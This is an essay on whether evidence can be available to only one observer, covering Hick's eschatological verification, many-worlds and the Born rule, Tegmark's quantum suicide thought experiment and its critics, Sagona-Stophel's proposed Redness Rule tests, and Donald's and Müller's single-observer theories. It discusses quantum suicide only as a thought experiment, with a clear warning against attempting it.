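In 1960 the philosopher John Hick answered critics who said that religious statements were empty because no observation could ever bear on them. He thought that a religious belief could still be a factual claim, and he imagined two people travelling along the same road. One believes that it leads to the Celestial City, and the other believes that it leads nowhere. They meet the same pleasant stretches and hardships, and nothing on the way shows which of them is right. But when they turn the last corner, it will be clear that one of them was right all along.

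On Hick's view, people who survived death could confirm the belief, but nobody could ever refute it. He compared it to the claim that the decimal digits of pi include three sevens in a row. Someone who works out enough digits may come across them, but if she hasn't found them yet, they might always be further on. (They do occur, and computers found them long ago.)

Hick seems right that a claim can be open to confirmation even if nothing could refute it. But evidence that a person may get later doesn't support the claim now. Both travellers in his parable expect the same hills and weather, so everything that happens on the road has a likelihood ratio of 1 and supports neither traveller's belief. Hick wasn't offering a proof, and he accepted that waking up after death wouldn't by itself show that God exists.

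The evidence for his claim could also reach more than one observer. If the Celestial City has other residents, they can compare their experiences, and the evidence could meet the publicity requirement among the dead. Some physicists have described stranger cases, in which two living people look at the same result and it counts as evidence for only one of them.

### Many worlds and the Born rule

Quantum mechanics describes an atom by listing the possible results of a measurement and giving each a number called an amplitude. An atom's spin, for example, might have an amplitude of 0.6 for "up" and 0.8 for "down". Physicists say such an atom is in a superposition of the two. The Born rule, which Max Born proposed in 1926, turns amplitudes into probabilities by squaring their size. Here 0.6² = 0.36 and 0.8² = 0.64, so a measurement will find the spin "up" 36% of the time and "down" 64% of the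 time.

Between measurements, the amplitudes change smoothly according to the Schrödinger equation, which involves no chance. In a common textbook account, the superposition collapses at random to a single result when somebody measures the atom, but the account has no exact definition of a measurement. In 1957 Hugh Everett proposed dropping the collapse and applying the equation to everything, including the person who measures.

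Tegmark (1997), in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, works out what follows. If the atom is "up", the observer ends up having seen "up", and if it is "down", she ends up having seen "down". The equation is linear, which means that a sum of two starting states leads to the sum of their two end states. So if the atom starts in the superposition above, the result is

0.6 × (atom up, observer saw up) + 0.8 × (atom down, observer saw down)

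Both parts remain, and each contains an observer who remembers one definite result. Contact with the surroundings soon stops the parts from noticeably affecting each other. Physicists call them branches, or worlds. The branches come from the equation itself, so Everett didn't add a law that the universe splits.

The results look random to observers inside the branches, although nothing is random from the outside. Ten measurements with equal amplitudes produce 1,024 branches, one for each sequence of up and down results. In 672 of them, the observer has seen between four and six ups, much as she would expect from tossing a coin.

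Counting branches gives the wrong answer when the amplitudes are unequal. If they are 0.6 and 0.8, counting makes the two results equally likely, but experiments agree with probabilities of 36% and 64%. Everett's supporters therefore have to explain why an observer should be more confident of being in a branch with a larger squared amplitude, or weight. Nikolić (2017), in *Interpretation miniatures*, compares the branches to twins. If one twin is heavier, that doesn't mean you are probably that twin. He concludes that the Born rule needs an extra assumption, but others think they can derive it.

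Many worlds and collapse predict the same results for ordinary experiments, which helps explain why the dispute has lasted so long. Tegmark reports that in an informal poll at a 1997 workshop, many worlds received 8 votes out of 48 and the "Copenhagen" view, usually associated with collapse, received 13.

### Tegmark's thought experiment

Tegmark could think of only one experiment that would distinguish many worlds from a single world, and nobody should ever try it. He imagines a woman whose survival depends on ten quantum events in a row, each with even odds. If there is only one world, her chance of surviving all ten is 1 in 1,024. If there are many, she is certain to survive in some branch. She has no experiences in the branches where she is dead, so Tegmark argues that she should expect to find herself alive. If she does, she can claim a likelihood ratio of 1,024 in favour of many worlds,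 because her survival was certain on that theory and had a probability of 1/1,024 on the other.

Even if the many-worlds interpretation is true, she is dead in branches that carry 1,023/1,024 of the total weight, and the people who loved her are grieving there. If the argument is mistaken, as most people who have written about it think, she has died for nothing. Anyone drawn to the idea should talk to someone they trust, a doctor, or a crisis line.

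Suppose a friend finds the woman alive after the tenth round. His chance of finding her alive was 1 in 1,024 under either theory, so his likelihood ratio is 1. Tegmark accepts this, writing that she could convince herself but never anyone else.

The man accused of stealing a letter had a memory that his colleagues lacked, but the woman and her friend both know that she is alive, and her friend has no reason to doubt anything she tells him. If they also began with the same priors, then by Aumann's theorem they normally could not knowingly disagree. Tegmark's argument therefore works only if "I survived" is different evidence from "she survived".

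### Whether her survival is evidence

Nikolić objects that people who survive ordinary Russian roulette also observe that they have survived. Dead players observe nothing, so no player could see a difference between the quantum game and the ordinary one.

This is true, but survival can still be evidence for the survivor. Suppose a patient wakes up after an operation that 90% of patients survive with a good surgeon and only 10% with a bad one. She could never have observed that the operation had failed, but waking up still favours a good surgeon over a bad one by 9 to 1. Her husband in the waiting room gets the same ratio, because a good surgeon makes it more likely that *she* wakes up. The many-worlds interpretation makes it certain that somebody with the woman's memories survives, but it is disputed whether it makes *her* any more likely to survive.

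The philosopher David Papineau thinks that a survivor's own survival doesn't confirm many worlds, according to *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*. When a physicist measures an atom and sees "up", nobody thinks her result confirms many worlds, even though the theory guaranteed that some version of her would see it. She has learned that *she* is the one who saw "up", which was no more likely on that theory than on any other. Papineau applies the same reasoning to the survivor.

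Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, reaches the same conclusion by counting. He wrote it because he feared people would act on Tegmark's argument. Suppose 200 people in a population of 10 billion face one round. If there is one world, about 100 of them will survive. If there are many, half of their "measure", Mallah's term for the total amount of their consciousness across all branches, will survive. Either way, the chance of finding yourself among the survivors is about 100 in 10 billion, so that observation has a likelihood ratio of 1.

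Mallah thinks that Tegmark confuses a share with an amount. After ten rounds, all the woman's remaining experience is of having survived, so its share is 100%. But the amount is only 1/1,024 of what it was, and the branches where she lives gain nothing from her deaths elsewhere. He calls each round equivalent, for all practical purposes, to a 50% chance of death. If one surviving branch could keep the whole original amount, a harmless measurement that leaves her alive in both branches would double the amount, and physicists would in effect create people by measuring atoms.

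Mallah allows an exception if the woman were the only observer who had ever existed. A single world would then probably have left nobody to notice anything, so her survival would favour many worlds. He accepts a similar argument about the laws of physics, which seem to permit life only because certain constants have suitable values. If there are many universes with different constants, we should not be surprised that some contain observers, or that we live in one of those.

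*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* argues that Papineau can't easily accept the many-universes explanation of why our universe permits life while rejecting Tegmark's. Critics say that many universes make it likely that *some* universe permits life, but no more likely that *this* one does. Papineau's objection has the same form, so if it works against the survivor's inference, it seems to work against the many-universes explanation as well.

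The paper identifies a second problem with Papineau's view of what a person is. Many supporters of many worlds follow Derek Parfit, who held that when a person splits, both successors can have an equal claim to be her, and no further fact makes one of them really her. On this view, the woman learns nothing from "I am the survivor", because nobody else is left for "I" to refer to. To learn something from it, she would have to have been a particular one of many identical women from the start, which these philosophers usually deny.

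Mallah's counting seems to avoid both problems. He can accept the argument from the constants, because without many universes there would probably be no observers at all, whereas the 10 billion exist whether or not there are many worlds. He also doesn't need a hidden fact about who the woman was. But he assumes she should reason as if someone had picked her at random from all observers, which many philosophers dispute. So rejecting Tegmark's argument has a drawback, though a smaller one than the paper suggests.

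The paper also asks whether somebody facing such a danger should expect to survive, and doubts that there is an objective answer. It favours expecting survival, based on a story in which people learn that their power stations should have destroyed the world many times over, but stop worrying after some decades. However, the survivors of any long danger may grow calm, whether there is one world or many, and the dead can't correct them, so their calm is little evidence about the risk. David Deutsch, one of the best-known supporters of many worlds, points out that the argument for expecting survival also assumes that people making decisions should ignore the histories in which they are absent. He guesses that this is false.

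### The Redness Rule

A claim in physics whose evidence could reach only one observer need not involve anyone's death. Sagona-Stophel (2023), in *Falsifiable Tests for Theories that Govern How an Individual's Conscious Experience Traverses*, suggests that extra laws may govern which branch a particular observer finds herself in. He wants as many people as possible to "individually verify" whether such laws exist.

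His main example is the Redness Rule, which he chose because it is simple, not because he thinks it is likely. A quantum event with even odds turns on either a red light or a blue one. Under the Born rule, you should see each colour half the time. Under the Redness Rule, you are less likely to find yourself in a branch where you see red, so you might see blue 60% of the time. The rule applies only if the colour is your first sign of the result. If you first learn the result another way, such as from a click, the Born rule holds.

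Other people's results would look normal to you even if the rule were true. Suppose a friend does the test in a sealed room. Until her result reaches you, the Schrödinger equation puts her in a superposition of having seen red and having seen blue. (Physicists call this situation Wigner's friend, after Eugene Wigner.) When she tells you "I saw red", you join one of the two branches. But you experienced a voice, not a red light, so the Redness Rule doesn't apply, and you hear "red" half the time. If a thousand strangers did the test, you would hear of about as many red flashes as blue ones.

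Sagona-Stophel admits a loophole. If your friend reported each red result by flashing a red light at you, the extra law would apply, and you would find that *her* results broke the Born rule. He had wanted to exclude any extra law that could make other people's results look abnormal, but that would exclude them all, because a friend can always report through the experience that the law concerns. He settles for a rule of thumb that an extra law is less plausible the more often ordinary communication would trigger it. For instance, people would probably have noticed a law about hearing certain words already. The loophole also means that someone else can do the experiment, as long as you see the red light.

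He proposes tests of other laws. One uses small electric shocks to look for a law that spares you pain, which he thinks a kindly creator might have included. Such a law would be an odd kindness, since you would still see everyone else suffer as much as before. Another test uses quantum events to choose the numbers on a lottery ticket. He says that winning would give you strong evidence that some such law exists, while seeing someone else win would give you none.

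He argues that each member of the scientific community can test the claim alone, in response to the objection that a claim the community can't test isn't science. He also asks how a reader could justify refusing a test that would reveal something about her own reality.

This proposal meets only half of the publicity requirement, because different investigators can use the method but it wouldn't bring them to agree. If the rule held for everybody, each tester would get strange results, while everyone she asked would report ordinary ones. The proposal is better than Hick's in one respect, since a tester who sees equal numbers of red and blue flashes has evidence against the rule.

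Her own record wouldn't be private either, since a colleague could read her tally of, say, 180 blue flashes out of 300. On Sagona-Stophel's account, the colleague should attribute it to luck, because he saw no flashes and had only the usual small chance of meeting such a tally. The two would be in the same position as Tegmark's survivor and her friend, drawing different conclusions from the same record.

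### How much a tester could learn

Sagona-Stophel recommends 300 flashes, one per second, and a standard significance test at the 5% level. To get a significant surplus of blue, the tester needs at least 168 blue flashes. With a 60% bias she would expect 180, but she would get fewer than 168 about 7% of the time, not less than 5% as he says. She needs about 320 flashes to bring that down to 5%.

He also says that the number of flashes needed grows exponentially as the bias gets smaller, but it grows with the inverse square of the bias, so half the bias needs four times as many flashes. A test for 55% takes about 1,300 flashes, and a test for 51% takes about 32,000. The longer test would take nine hours, which is feasible for a determined person.

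If the first test is positive, he tells her to repeat it. Suppose that a real bias would pass each test 95% of the time and chance alone 5% of the time. Two passes then have a likelihood ratio of (0.95/0.05)² = 361. If she first gave the Redness Rule a one-in-a-million chance of being true, she should now give it about 0.04%. One in a million may be too high, since a rule about green or the smell of coffee would be just as plausible.

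She can do better by using the tally itself. The likelihood ratio for 180 blue flashes out of 300 is

(0.6/0.5)¹⁸⁰ × (0.4/0.5)¹²⁰ ≈ 420

If the equipment is certain to be fair, two such tallies have a combined ratio of about 176,000, which would raise the probability of the Redness Rule from one in a million to about 15%. But if there was initially one chance in a thousand that the equipment favoured blue by the same amount, the flashes can't change the relative odds of the fault and the rule, because both predict the same tallies. The fault remains a thousand times more probable, so however many flashes she counts, her confidence in the Redness Rule can't rise above about 0.1%.

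Sagona-Stophel asks for a partner to calibrate the equipment and report the results both in speech and in writing. The tester could also have the partner swap the two lights halfway through. A fault in the source would then start to favour red, while the Redness Rule would go on favouring blue. The tester would still have to consider smaller problems, such as whether she was more inclined to write down a blue flash than a red one.

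Even with perfect equipment and honest, careful testers, some people would get positive results by chance. If a thousand people did the test and there were no such rule, about 50 would pass once, and two or three of those would pass again. On Sagona-Stophel's theory, those who passed shouldn't be discouraged to hear that nearly everyone else had failed, because each of them would hear the same thing if the rule were true.

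### What "you find yourself" adds

These calculations assume that it is meaningful to say the tester is more likely to find herself in a branch with extra blue. Under the many-worlds interpretation, after 300 flashes there is a version of her for every possible sequence. Some versions count 180 blue flashes whether or not there is a Redness Rule. The rule doesn't add or remove branches or change their amplitudes, so it is hard to see what difference it makes.

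Sagona-Stophel writes of experience "traversing" the branches, as though a single stream of consciousness took one path at every fork. That would give the rule something to govern, but it creates a problem about other people. He says that a friend under such a rule would always find himself in the branch with the favoured colour, while you could find yourself in either. So when you hear your friend report the other colour, his stream of consciousness is in another branch, and the person in front of you has either no experience or somebody else's. The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer discussed this problem in 1988, when they considered a theory in which each person has one mind that follows one path. They preferred a theory in which each person has infinitely many minds, so that every branch would have some.

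Mallah denies that there is any stream to follow. He says that a person goes down both paths or neither, depending on how we define a person, and that the choice of definition makes no difference to anything real.

Sagona-Stophel could reply that the Born rule has the same problem. Supporters of many worlds also say that you will probably find yourself in an ordinary-looking branch, although versions of you exist in all the others. If a result could not be evidence whenever some version of you was bound to see it, no experiment could be evidence for anything under many worlds.

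This is a good reply, and Tegmark describes one way to answer it. Suppose the observer sleeps through the measurement, and the result decides which of two identical rooms she wakes up in. When she wakes, she doesn't know which room she is in, so it makes sense to ask how confident she should be about it. She can use the squared amplitudes, which are already part of many worlds, as weights. Mallah adds that if all her versions rely on those weights, most of her consciousness will be in versions who predict well.

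The Redness Rule would need a second set of weights that applied only to her and that the amplitudes didn't determine. Versions with at least 180 blue flashes make up about 0.03% of the total by the ordinary weights, but would make up about half by the second set. If the second set makes sense, her tally is evidence for it. If it doesn't, she is just one of the versions who had to exist. She can't tell from her tally which is the case.

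The difficulty is easier to see in a case where the versions can meet. In one hypothetical case, a machine copies a sleeping woman, so that one copy wakes in a blue room and the other in a green room. It then copies both of them in the same way, and continues for ten rounds in all, until 1,024 women each remember ten rooms. On one theory, the woman has a 90% chance of finding herself in the blue room each time. For the copy who remembers ten blue rooms, the likelihood ratio favouring this theory over even chances is (0.9/0.5)¹⁰, or about 357. The memories of 56 copies favour the 90% theory, while those of the other 968 count against it.

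If all 1,024 women gathered in a hall, they would find exactly these memories whether the theory was true or false. Looking again at her own memories, however clear, would not help any of them. Quantum branches can't meet like this, which makes the difficulty easier to overlook but doesn't remove it.

### Probabilities for one observer

Two physicists have tried to define more exactly what probability could mean for a single observer. Donald (1999), in *Progress in a Many-Minds Interpretation of Quantum Theory*, starts by defining an observer. He describes a brain as a finite set of switches, such as small patches of nerve-cell wall that can be in one of two electrical states. A person's history is the pattern of which switches were in which states and how these events were arranged in space and time. At any moment the pattern can continue in only finitely many ways, and Donald's theory gives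 each one a probability, so having experiences is like watching a particular game of chance.

This gives "you find yourself" a definite meaning, but it requires a new law of nature that links minds to patterns of this kind. Donald calls his hypothesis speculative. Unlike Sagona-Stophel, he doesn't expect anyone to get strange results. He argues that a typical person will see the usual quantum statistics and live among people who accept quantum theory. He also wants to avoid the idea that observers shape what happens to them, whereas Sagona-Stophel hopes that one of his extra laws might make room for free will. Each of Donald's probabilities belongs to one observer, but they normally agree with what everyone else finds, so they are private in a weaker sense.

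In his 2026 talk *Algorithmic idealism*, the physicist Markus Müller distinguishes public experiments, whose outcomes several people can observe, from private ones, whose outcomes perhaps only one person can. His examples of private experiments include being copied, dying, and being simulated on a computer. He is interested in outcomes a person could state in words, such as "I woke up in the blue room", and leaves out questions such as whether red feels the same to you as it does to me.

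In one of the thought experiments on his slides, a machine copies a woman called Freya. One copy wakes in a blue room and the other in a green room, and each notes the colour. Both go back to sleep, and the experimenters erase their memories of the rooms and merge them into one Freya. Each copy had excellent first-person evidence about the colour of her room, but after the merger, nobody has that evidence, including Freya.

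Physicists usually predict what someone will see by modelling the world and working out where she is in it. Müller argues that this sometimes fails because no single set of probabilities covers what everybody will observe. Several people may each have good predictions that don't fit together into one account. Even a single person may be unable to work out from physics what to expect. Freya, for example, can predict that there will be a copy of her in each room, but not which room she should expect to see.

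Müller therefore starts from the question of what an observer should expect next. *Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* summarises an earlier version of his theory, in which a string of ones and zeros represents the observer's state and each string that might follow has a probability. The theory uses algorithmic probability, which favours strings that a short computer program could produce. *Algorithmic idealism (2024)* requires the theory to agree with existing physics in ordinary situations, explain why we seem to live in a world of chance with simple laws, and make definite predictions for cases such as simulated people.

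The first two tasks matter most to outsiders, because outsiders can check them. Physicists accept some claims that only one observer could confirm. According to general relativity, somebody who fell into a very large black hole would notice nothing special as she crossed its edge, though she could never send word back. Many physicists believe this because the theory has passed so many public tests elsewhere, though some have questioned it. Public tests could likewise give people reason to trust a theory like Müller's about private experiments. They can't do this for the Redness Rule, because Sagona-Stophel designed it to leave everyone else's results unchanged.

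Müller's theory does not yet warrant that trust. His rigorous proofs concern a simplified model that he says needs improving. *Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* notes that the earlier version didn't try to derive the actual laws of motion, and that Müller thought it rather solipsistic. *Algorithmic Idealism I (2024)* admits that its first version sometimes presented proposed solutions as established results, and now calls the approach a research programme. Even if the programme succeeds, its success in public experiments would have to support its predictions about copied people. If it implied that Freya was 90% likely to wake in the blue room, each room would still contain one copy, and the copy in the blue room would have had the same experience if the theory were false.
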